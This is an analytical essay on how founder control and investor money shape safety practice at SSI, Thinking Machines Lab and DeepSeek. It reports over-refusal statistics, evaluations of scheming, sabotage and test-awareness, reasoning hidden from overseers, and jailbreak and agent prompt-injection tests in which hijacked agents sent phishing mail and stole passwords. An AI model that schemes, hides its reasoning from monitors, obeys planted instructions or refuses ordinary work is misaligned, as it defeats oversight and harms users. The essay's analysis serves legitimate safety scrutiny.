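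In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said Meta had offered to acquire SSI while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He "said no", but Gross, then chief executive, "in some sense said yes" and went to Meta. SSI's *Updates* (2025) dates Gross's departure to 29 June 2025. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president, and the technical team continued to report to Sutskever. He told Patel that Gross had gained a lot of ready cash by leaving and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Gross publicly wished the lab well and wrote that he expected "miracles" from it, according to CTech's *I expect miracles*.

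CTech also reported that Meta took a stake in Gross's venture arm. His firm, NFDG, was one of SSI's first investors, so Meta may have gained a small indirect interest in the lab it failed to buy. Such an interest would not normally carry voting rights in SSI.

The price Meta offered is not known. But a sale at $32 billion would have given SSI's first investors about six times their money in less than a year, so some of them must have been tempted. Either they agreed with Sutskever or they could not overrule him. His refusal to sell is weak evidence of caution, as any founder's would be. The episode also left him with more formal power.

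The funding rounds allow a rough estimate of how many votes he could have.

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | About 20% |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | About $32 billion | About 6% |
| July 2026 (Nvidia) | $5 billion, reportedly | Not disclosed | Up to about 14% |

The estimates assume that the first two valuations include the new money and that Nvidia paid at least the 2025 price. The founders and staff would then still own at least

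0.80 × 0.94 × 0.86 ≈ 65%

of SSI. With one vote per share, they would have a comfortable majority as a group, but Sutskever would need more than three-quarters of their shares to have one alone. With ten votes per share, he could do it with far less. He probably does control SSI, then, but it could also be that he and Levy have to agree, or that he depends on the staff. In 2017 he objected to Musk's bid for sole control of OpenAI whatever Musk's intentions were, and the objection would apply equally to him.

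### What the investors can demand

Sutskever is not known to have paid for any significant part of this himself. The first billion came from NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel. Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia had invested by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. SSI is therefore a test of what a founder can do with voting control when he isn't the one funding the company.

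Nvidia's second investment in SSI was by far the largest. Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, put it at $5 billion in equity, citing one person briefed on the deal, and reported that the two companies had agreed on it within weeks. They announced it on 27 July 2026 without giving the amount. In their joint statement, Nvidia (2026) called its investment "substantial" and wrote that it had obtained "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research before investing. SSI would also get Nvidia's newest computers, the Vera Rubin systems. SSI wrote on X that the money would increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

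Neither company disclosed what rights Nvidia received in return. Investors in private companies often get regular information about the business and a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale or a new class of shares, and some also get a board seat. A $5 billion investor very likely has at least one of these rights, but they would not necessarily include any say over releases.

Nvidia is also SSI's supplier. Until the deal, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that Nvidia would probably recoup its investment as SSI bought its processors. Because Nvidia earns money when SSI buys its chips, it has less reason than a venture fund to insist on a product soon, and plenty of reason to want SSI to train larger models.

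Venture funds usually run for ten years, so the first of SSI's will want a sale or a listing by roughly 2034. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he expected an AI able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. If the later dates are right, his investors will want their money back before SSI has built superintelligence. A majority of the votes would let him refuse to sell, but he would still need someone to fund more computing power.

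Scaling up brings that moment closer. Suppose, for illustration, that SSI spent $300 million a year on computing before the deal. Ten times as much computing at half the price per unit would cost $1.5 billion a year, so $5 billion would last a little over three years. Without the expansion, it would have lasted more than sixteen years. In July 2026, SSI chose to compete at the frontier and go back to investors every few years, rather than stay small and independent of new investors for a long time.

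Globes reported in August 2026 that some of SSI's investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, the kind of pressure the founders had promised to keep out. The article named no one who had said so, and much of it is rumour, so this is only weak evidence.

### From a straight shot to a first model

Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot, and he answered "Maybe." He argued for it on the grounds that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, while SSI could stay out until it was ready. In the terms used earlier, a lab without customers loses no sales by waiting, so its *c* is low.

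Sutskever gave two reasons why the plan might change. One was practical, that superintelligence might take a long time to build. He didn't explain why that would matter, but presumably investors won't fund a lab for twenty years without a return. If so, this is still commercial pressure, but it builds more slowly. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

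His other reason was safety. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", because even people who work on AI cannot imagine what a very powerful system would be like. He thought an essay about such a system would persuade few people, but seeing one in action would push governments and the public to respond and make AI companies "much more paranoid" about safety.

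Patel offered a different argument for gradual release. He said aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he could not see why AI would be an exception. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He pictures superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, so its release would include trial and error at work.

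Sutskever partly acknowledged a drawback to showing people a powerful AI. He expected that once a new kind of model succeeded, other companies would see that "something different is possible" and try to work out how it was done. The release that alarms governments would therefore also start a race to copy it. Whether gradual release makes the world safer depends on whether governments or companies respond faster, and in the last few years companies have usually been faster than legislatures.

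A model that keeps learning after its release would also be harder to test. A system card describes a model as it was when tested. If the model then learns from customers for six months, it may gain new abilities or lose some of its restraints, and the card will no longer describe the system in use. SSI would need to keep testing the model and be able to undo what it had learned. Globes cited experts who think SSI's model may update itself in this way while it reads, and noted that earlier attempts at such training had sometimes damaged a model's safety restraints.

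Reports that a release was near came from investors. In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that the lab planned to publish its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to what would be the most important model release of the year. He didn't name the lab, and the main reason to think he meant SSI is that his firm has invested in it. The announcement with Nvidia a few weeks earlier had still called SSI a straight-shot lab with one product. SSI had no plans to sell AI products soon, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Both accounts could be true if SSI meant to publish a model without charging for it.

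August has passed and SSI does not appear to have released a model, so there is no system card to examine either. The delay might mean that tests found a problem, the model disappointed its makers, or Baker was wrong about the date.

### Caution or secrecy

Keeping a model private prevents some harms, because strangers cannot use it to plan an attack and it cannot mislead millions of people. But other risks begin before release. Thieves could copy the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could behave dangerously while the lab uses it for research. For a lab that intends to go directly to superintelligence, these internal risks may be the largest, and they grow as the lab's computing power increases.

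SSI also probably had nothing to hold back for most of its existence. The lab wrote in July 2026 that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling", which suggests that until then it had promising experiments but no frontier model. If so, it deserves little credit for not releasing a product. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* observes, with some sarcasm, that having no product can even be good for business, because investors will judge a company by its revenue once it has any.

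SSI's safety practices are largely unknown. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company had published no notable models or research papers by July 2026. For most of its first two years, its website held little beyond the founding statement, brief updates and an invitation to apply for jobs. SSI has no well-known safety framework or set of test results. California's law is unlikely to force it to publish either yet, since the law's strictest requirements do not apply to a lab without revenue.

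In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said he wants to build AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thinks may be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this might be a poor way to keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He would also like some limit on the power of the strongest systems but was not sure how to impose one. He presented these as thoughts about an unsolved problem, and they fall far short of a rule for when SSI should stop a training run.

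SSI's defenders reasonably reply that secrecy can be a form of caution. SSI treats safety and capability as one technical problem, and Sutskever thinks both depend on understanding how AI applies what it has learned to new situations. A paper on how to make such a system safe might therefore also teach competitors how to build it, and nothing would oblige them to adopt the safety measures. If SSI has found a better way for machines to learn, its two years of silence may have done more for safety than a dozen system cards would have. What outsiders have seen so far is consistent with that possibility.

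This is a strong argument for keeping the method secret, but it doesn't justify everything SSI has withheld. The lab could publish which test results would make it pause, what standard it follows to protect its models from theft, and who can halt an experiment, all without revealing how its AI learns. It could also let outside safety testers examine the research in confidence, as it did with Nvidia before Nvidia invested. That review was meant to inform the investment, and neither company has said that it covered safety.

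## Thinking Machines Lab: founder votes, venture money and open weights

Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, four months after Sutskever, and started Thinking Machines Lab the following February. She has voting control of the lab but, like Sutskever, relies on outside investors for money. SSI has not released a model. Thinking Machines Lab has released several, most of which anyone can download, and published a model card with each, so there is more evidence about how Murati handles safety than there is for Sutskever.

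### Why investors accepted the terms

Under the reported terms of the 2025 seed round, Murati's board vote outweighs all the other directors' votes combined, and the founding team's shares carry 100 times the normal number of votes. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, judged this tighter control than Zuckerberg has at Meta.

Greg Sands, who founded the venture firm Costanoa Ventures, told Garfinkle that the weighted vote solves a real problem for founders, because investors can outnumber them on the board after a few funding rounds. In 25 years of investing, Sands had seen such a vote only once before, in another deal that same month. He thought Murati could get it because of her record and because the possible profits from AI are so large.

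Another investor, Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings, said terms like these sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. That is often true in ordinary times, but not in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023.

Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained why investors might accept the risk. He expected that if the lab failed, a company like Microsoft would still pay one or two billion dollars for the team. Venture investors usually have a liquidation preference, which entitles them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. The seed investors put about $2 billion into a company valued at $10 billion beforehand, so they own about a sixth of it. In a $3 billion sale, a sixth would be only $500 million, but the usual preference would return their full $2 billion. They would lose little in a bad outcome and could make a fortune if the lab became the next Google.

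Butler's reasoning has two weaknesses. The investors' liquidation preference pays out only if the lab is sold or wound up, and Murati can refuse a sale. A rival can also hire the researchers one by one without buying the company, which would make the preference worthless.

Garfinkle wrote that founders have to keep earning such terms, and that new investors will ask for more traditional ones after mediocre results. Thinking Machines Lab has raised more money since then, but nobody appears to have reported a change to Murati's vote. The lab is also a public benefit corporation, according to Wikiwand's *Thinking Machines Lab*. xAI had the same status and gave it up within about a year.

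### Staff who could leave

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the lab lost three of its six original co-founders, including its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and a senior researcher. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes a dispute before some of them left. Three staff members were unhappy with the lab's direction and proposed that Murati give Zoph the final say on technical decisions. She replied that she was unhappy with how little Zoph was getting done. The three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

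Staff continued to leave, and in November Стаценко (2026) reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had gone, some of them to Meta. Thinking Machines Lab had only about 100 employees in 2026, so it could not easily replace experienced researchers from within.

Senior researchers who disagree with the chief executive of an ordinary lab can appeal to the directors, but at Thinking Machines Lab the directors could not outvote Murati. Her researchers had to persuade her, accept her decision or leave, and leaving was easy because rivals were eager to hire them. Founder control may therefore make departures more likely, although OpenAI and other labs without a controlling founder have also lost many senior people.

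Investors cannot remove Murati, but the threat of staff leaving still constrains her. Each departure slows the research, makes the next funding round harder to raise and encourages others to go. To keep her staff, she has to offer them interesting work, plenty of computing power and shares that rise in value. All of these depend on the lab's visible progress, which gives her a reason to release models. Researchers worried about a dangerous model could also threaten to leave unless she delayed it, but those in the reported dispute wanted more control over technical decisions, and no account of it mentions safety.

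### The search for money

The lab's fundraising has been less smooth than the seed round suggested.

| When | Amount | Valuation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | About $2 billion | $10 billion before the investment | Completed |
| November 2025 | Up to $5 billion sought | At least $50 billion | Talks failed |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Completed |
| September to November 2026 | $5–6 billion sought | At least $40 billion before the investment | No announced completion by early December |

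The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* described the company's attempt to raise money in November 2025, when it was nine months old and its only product was Tinker, a service for customising open models. That attempt failed. Forkast linked the lower valuation in the next attempt to the co-founders' departures, but allowed that the whole market might have cooled.

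The Information reported the new talks on 3 September 2026 in *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, first giving the amount as at least $1 billion and later updating it to $5–6 billion. Many outlets repeated the first figure and missed the update, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. Accel was in talks to lead the round, and Nvidia would supply about half the money. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. As an existing shareholder, the firm gains from a high valuation, so its account is not neutral. Two months later, Стаценко still described the lab as preparing to raise the money.

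At those prices, a $5 billion investment would buy about 11% of the company (5 / 45). A sale of that size would not threaten Murati's board vote or the founding team's majority. Investors could still insist on a more ordinary board before investing, and after one failed round they have more leverage to do so than in 2025.

Nvidia has the most leverage because it is both an investor and a supplier. When it announced their partnership, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) committed to installing at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers, starting in early 2027. Computers on that scale generally cost tens of billions of dollars, so unless the lab rents them, even a successful funding round would pay for only part of them.

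Murati's lab tried and failed to raise money in late 2025, when it had no model of its own. It released one in July 2026 and was back in talks by September. It released another on 5 November, the day it announced the start of the $5 billion round, according to a machine-written DoNews item, *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. The timing fits the idea that running low on money encourages a lab to release models. It does not show that the lab hurried its safety tests, since AI companies also release models to attract customers.

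### Inkling and its model card

The lab released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download it and the lab cannot recall it. The same day, the lab published the model card and its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a document for the European market. The model cards for several Grok models did not appear on the day of release.

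The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests for three kinds of danger. The lab examined how the model treats ordinary users, including whether it flatters or manipulates them, encourages emotional dependence or agrees with their delusions. Outside testers held long conversations with it, because some of these problems appear only after many exchanges. The lab also tested what the model knew about weapons and hacking and how much practical help it could give, using both the normal model and versions trained not to refuse. Finally, it looked for deception and sabotage, and found the model well below the frontier in the abilities that would make a loss of control dangerous.

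The lab concluded that Inkling would not add material risk beyond that of open models already available. It admitted that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or made indirectly. It advised putting filters such as Llama Guard around the model. Honest companies may add these filters, but someone who downloads Inkling to misuse it will not.

The card includes scores on FORTRESS, a test that mixes dangerous requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that look similar.

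| Model | Weights | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |

At launch, Thinking Machines Lab advertised Inkling as having the strongest built-in safeguards of the open models it had compared on this test. The claim is accurate, but Inkling's lead over Nemotron is less than half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Inkling did clearly better than Nemotron at answering harmless questions.

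These scores measure refusals, which anyone with the weights can train away. For an open model, what Inkling can do without those refusals matters more. The lab published only its conclusions about that, without numbers, so readers can't check them as they can the refusal scores.

Willison (2026), the programmer who had complained about Grok 4's missing card, wrote in *Inkling* that the model's card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and that the linked document on training data contained almost nothing of interest. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave Inkling's public training summary a C+. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of training used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The card's section on training data mentions synthetic data but not Kimi. The source of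 the data matters for safety because a model can pick up another model's weaknesses from its output. However, Inkling refused far more of the dangerous FORTRESS requests than Kimi K2.5, which refused 54.1%.

### The argument for open weights

On 31 July, 16 days after releasing Inkling, the lab explained its decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It argued that open models let many people shape AI and inspect the choices its makers built in, while closed models concentrate knowledge in a few companies. It acknowledged that criminals can download open models too. As an example of the danger, it cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks. The lab asked whether society would be safer if everyone had such a model, but did not claim to know the answer.

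It proposed widening access in stages. A lab might first let a few trusted defenders use a model through its own servers, then let the public use it there while watching for misuse. Next it could let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights. It would publish the weights only if the evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. Until then, the lab could still cut off a user or withdraw the model.

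The lab says four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to extract help with weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. Separately, the lab fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of dangerous knowledge. The altered versions gave no new help compared with existing open models. This is the right experiment for an open release, because it copies what a malicious user would do first. However, the lab chose the testers, and the public has mostly the lab's own summary of their findings.

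Its central claim is that Inkling adds little risk because people can already download models at least as strong. For a single release this is a good argument. An attacker who can get an equally capable model elsewhere gains nothing from Inkling, and withholding it would deprive honest users. The lab also recognised that matching existing models was not enough to rule out added risk, and considered whether harmful knowledge would be easier to use because Inkling can handle images and sound or is easy to customise.

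The argument becomes weaker when many labs use it in turn, because each new model becomes part of the standard for the next. Suppose that tests cannot detect an increase of less than 5% in the help a model gives an attacker. Fifteen successive releases could each add almost 5% and pass, and the last model would give about twice as much help as the standard the first one had to meet:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1.

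A fixed limit would prevent this, but the lab does not have one yet. It called its post a high-level framework and promised a fuller one with access criteria and stop conditions. Until it publishes those, outsiders cannot tell whether the lab follows its own rules, because it has set very few. The lab also did not name the person who decides whether a model moves to the next stage, but Murati's board vote lets her make or reverse that decision alone.

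The lab also announced that it would soon offer Tinker safety grants to people who work on defences against misuse, but did not give an amount. The grants could pay for research that its small staff cannot do, particularly on how fine-tuning removes safeguards. They would also encourage researchers to use the lab's own product, which is acceptable if recipients are free to publish unflattering results.

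### What came with the later models

The lab held back a smaller model, Inkling-Small, in July because it had not finished testing it. It released the weights 15 days after Inkling's and published the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) the same day. Outsiders rarely see a lab delay a release for testing, but the lab gave up very little by waiting because the larger model was already out.

The lab followed its staged approach more closely with Inkling 2 Small. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, it offered the model only through Tinker, with a model card, and withheld the weights until outside safety testing was complete. It expected to publish them the following week. Setting a date before the results were in suggests it did not expect the testers to find anything serious, and a week would leave little time to fix a problem. Customers had access while the testing continued,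 though the lab could still withdraw the model. Earlier, it had tested unfinished versions on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

Inkling 2 Small also brings the lab closer to the point where it can no longer justify a release by pointing to existing models. Artificial Analysis gave it 31 points on a general index of ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and expected it to be the strongest open model from outside China once its weights were released (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The lab can still argue that it adds little risk as long as stronger Chinese models are available for download, but it will need a different justification if it overtakes them.

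Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough to run on a laptop, followed on 20 November, with open weights and a card on the first day. The model passes each word, or piece of a word, through its middle layers three times, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This could make it harder to supervise, since people often check a model by reading its written reasoning. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports the lab's investigation of this. Without written reasoning, a research version could manage tasks of about 16 seconds with one pass and about 37 seconds with three. Its written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and it showed no upward trend in tests of sabotage.

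Thinking Machines published a measurement of how a design choice might weaken oversight, which is better practice than most of what Musk's lab has put in its model cards. Thinking Machines ran the experiments on a related research model, so they are only indirect evidence about Inkling 2 Mini, but it released the research model too, so others can repeat the tests.

### Murati on structural checks

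In June 2026, in her first major public appearance in 18 months, Murati discussed Altman's dismissal and argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks, according to Dina's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026). She served as OpenAI's interim chief executive during that crisis. Yet at her own lab she holds a vote that removes the board's power to check her. She does not appear to have explained publicly how she reconciles that vote with her argument.

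She may have meant laws and outside oversight, which would apply to her as well. She may also have concluded from the events of 2023 that a board that acts suddenly and explains little is a poor check, and that a founder needs protection from such a board. But a founder she distrusted could make the same argument, and Sutskever's objection to Musk's control of OpenAI applies to her too.

Murati could keep most of the protection her weighted vote gives her and still accept a check on her safety decisions. Investors justified the weighted vote as a defence against losing the company to a board full of investors, which does not require her to have the final say on whether a model is safe to release. An independent committee could block the release of weights while she kept control over sales, budgets and hiring. Such a committee would be especially useful at this lab because nobody can undo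 the release of an unsafe model's weights.

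## DeepSeek: a lab paid for by its founder's hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek at least as firmly as Musk controls his AI lab, so comparing the two labs helps separate the effects of founder control from those of Musk's personality. Until June 2026, DeepSeek was also the only leading lab funded almost entirely by its founder. Liang used the freedom this gave him mainly to do research and published little about safety.

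### How High-Flyer paid for the lab

Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, trades using mathematical models. It bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China, and in May 2023 Liang announced that it would pursue AGI. According to *Liang Wenfeng*, a biographical article, venture firms were reluctant to invest in DeepSeek because they saw little chance of a quick exit. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026) reports that High-Flyer paid all of DeepSeek's costs from its own funds until 2026.

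That money was not quite all Liang's. Shortly before the first outside investment, he owned 34% of DeepSeek directly and a partnership owned the other 66%. His effective stake was 84.3%, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*. He therefore owned about three-quarters of the partnership:

(84.3 − 34) / 66 ≈ 76%.

The rest presumably belonged to colleagues. Still, Liang could fund a long research project without persuading anyone outside his companies. The main threat to that funding was a period of poor investment returns at High-Flyer.

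After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that tried to invest. Liang turned investors down because he worried their money might change the lab's practice of giving its models away, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*. According to Sinocism, a newsletter on China, he once stated a principle of "no fundraising, no IPO".

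### What the investors got in 2026

Liang gave up that principle in 2026, but he was the largest investor in the first round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang put in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) of the 50 billion raised. All or most of the money in the second round came from other investors. Liang's contribution was about 13% of the roughly 156.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised over the two rounds.

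Liang's control hardly changed. Most outside investors bought into two limited partnerships that own DeepSeek shares. A company called Hangzhou Chengce makes the decisions in both partnerships, and Liang owns 99% of that company, as 刘 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*. The investors share in any profits, but Liang decides how the partnerships vote. The exception is the state's AI fund, which holds its shares directly.

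中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists all the holdings after the second round. Liang has 25.60% in his own name and controls partnerships with 49.70%, 17.27% and 7.04%, which gives him

25.60 + 49.70 + 17.27 + 7.04 = 99.61%

of the votes. The state fund has the remaining 0.39%.

| Date | Liang's economic stake | Votes he controls |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, before outside money | 84.3% | 100% |
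| August 2026, after the first round | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| November 2026, after the second round | 67.4% | 99.6% |

The August figures come from WireScreen (2026), which traces Chinese company records, and from a statement DeepSeek had to supply when it bought shares in the robot maker Unitree, reported in 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives the 67.4% as an estimate. This fits the August figure of 81.6%, because the new shares make up 17.4% of the company and 81.6% × (1 − 0.174) = 67.4%.

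This arrangement protects a founder's control even better than supervoting shares do, because Liang can keep selling new shares through partnerships like these and still hold nearly all the votes, regardless of the size of his own stake.

Liang also showed how little he needed any particular investor. In July 2026 someone leaked what appeared to be a transcript of a four-hour meeting he had held with the first round's investors. According to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), DeepSeek then suspended the second round, partly because the reports annoyed him. The round resumed within weeks and ended at about twice its original target of 50 billion yuan.

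### What Liang wants to do with his freedom

Liang has not confirmed the transcript, but Jiang's sources gave a similar account of the meeting a month before the leak. They said he told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) reports that, in the leaked version, he says the lab is not competing for consumer traffic or business revenue. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that he considered closing the lab's consumer products in 2025 but kept them because their users were so loyal.

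According to the argument for founder control, such a founder will have room for caution. DeepSeek stood to lose little money by waiting, so its *c* in the earlier formula was low. Liang also seems to care less than Musk about being first. ChinaTalk found that he does not sound as if he is racing against time, and he told investors that researchers rarely work overtime.

Yet he seems to have used this freedom for research rather than safety. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang called false statements by the model a product problem that DeepSeek would fix but that "isn't a priority". Above all, he wanted each model to help the lab build the next one faster, an ability that other labs monitor as a risk.

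People are unlikely to voice private worries at a fundraising meeting, and the investors apparently did not ask about safety either. Others at DeepSeek have spoken about the dangers. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, said at a conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and that technology companies should warn people about the jobs at risk. But Chen was talking about unemployment, and he did not propose any test that a model should pass before release.

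Commercial pressure has grown since the lab took outside money, even though the investors have almost no votes. DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer in September 2026 and reportedly plans to apply for a stock market listing by the end of the year. In November it began charging developers separately for tools such as web search, according to the business site Huxiu. Liang told investors that if progress stopped, selling access to the models could support a listed company. He has enough votes to refuse a listing, but once he wants one, he has a reason to show steady revenue.

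### Detailed papers with little about safety

DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models and unusually detailed papers on how it built them. Starting with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it has used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change a model for almost any purpose. The papers contain much less about safety.

| Model | Release | Safety results in the first technical paper |
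|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | November 2023 | Answers to 2,400 questions, plus a public refusal test |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | None on the model's own answers |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V4 | April 2026 | Unclear |

For its first large language model, DeepSeek assembled a team of 20 people to write and check safety questions, and it published the results in January 2024. The V3 paper is more than 50 pages long, but its only safety score measures how well V3 judges other models' answers. The first R1 paper mentions that DeepSeek trained the model to be harmless but doesn't report whether the training made it safe. It does report that the training lowered R1's score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 refused so many questions that it scored below V3, and without the safety training it would have scored over 70%.

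DeepSeek published its first safety results for R1 on 17 September 2025, 240 days after releasing the model, in a revised version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. xAI, by comparison, took 42 days to publish Grok 4's model card. Reviewers had asked for more information on safety, and DeepSeek added a long supplement covering public tests, 1,120 questions written by the lab, tests in 50 languages and attempts to jailbreak the model. DeepSeek rated R1's inherent safety as moderate, about the same as that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. It also warned that jailbreaks could make R1 produce workable plans for explosives and that users could remove its protections by training it further.

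The results were much better when DeepSeek added a filter like the one it uses in its own service, which looks for risky words and then has a second model review the conversation. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter, so the unfiltered results matter more for an open release. The supplement is good evidence that DeepSeek can test a model thoroughly, but it came too late to help anyone decide whether to use R1, and by then nobody could take back the weights.

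DeepSeek had also promised to do such testing in December 2024, when it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The signatories agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments set no required test scores and no penalties. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without publishing any such safety tests. It also hasn't published a staged argument for open weights like the one Thinking Machines Lab gave for Inkling.

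Neither Liang's control nor the lab's funding changed between January 2024, when DeepSeek reported safety tests, and a year later, when it did not. DeepSeek then did more in response to reviewers at *Nature* than it had done to keep its own promise, perhaps because it wanted their approval to publish.

### What independent tests found

In January 2025, within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to jailbreak the model with 50 harmful requests chosen at random from a public test, and all 50 attempts succeeded.

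| Model | Weights | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Closed | 26% |

Fifty requests are enough to show that R1's protections were very weak. If it had blocked 6% of such attacks, the chance of 50 successes in a row would have been 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%. The table also supports DeepSeek's later comparison of R1 with GPT-4o. The two worst models both came from founder-controlled companies, but both also had open weights, and GPT-4o did almost as badly.

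The largest published evaluation is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US standards institute NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic, using 19 tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two main safety results:

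- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- When R1-0528 worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in its material. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

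R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. That is a legitimate concern for users, but it measures political content and is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also enforces the limits on selling chips to China. The commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. GPT-5 was also newer than R1-0528, and AI companies had improved their defences quickly. Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by the choice of models compared. Cisco had also found R1 easy to jailbreak, and DeepSeek's own supplement describes it the same way. DeepSeek does not appear to have replied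 publicly to the evaluation.

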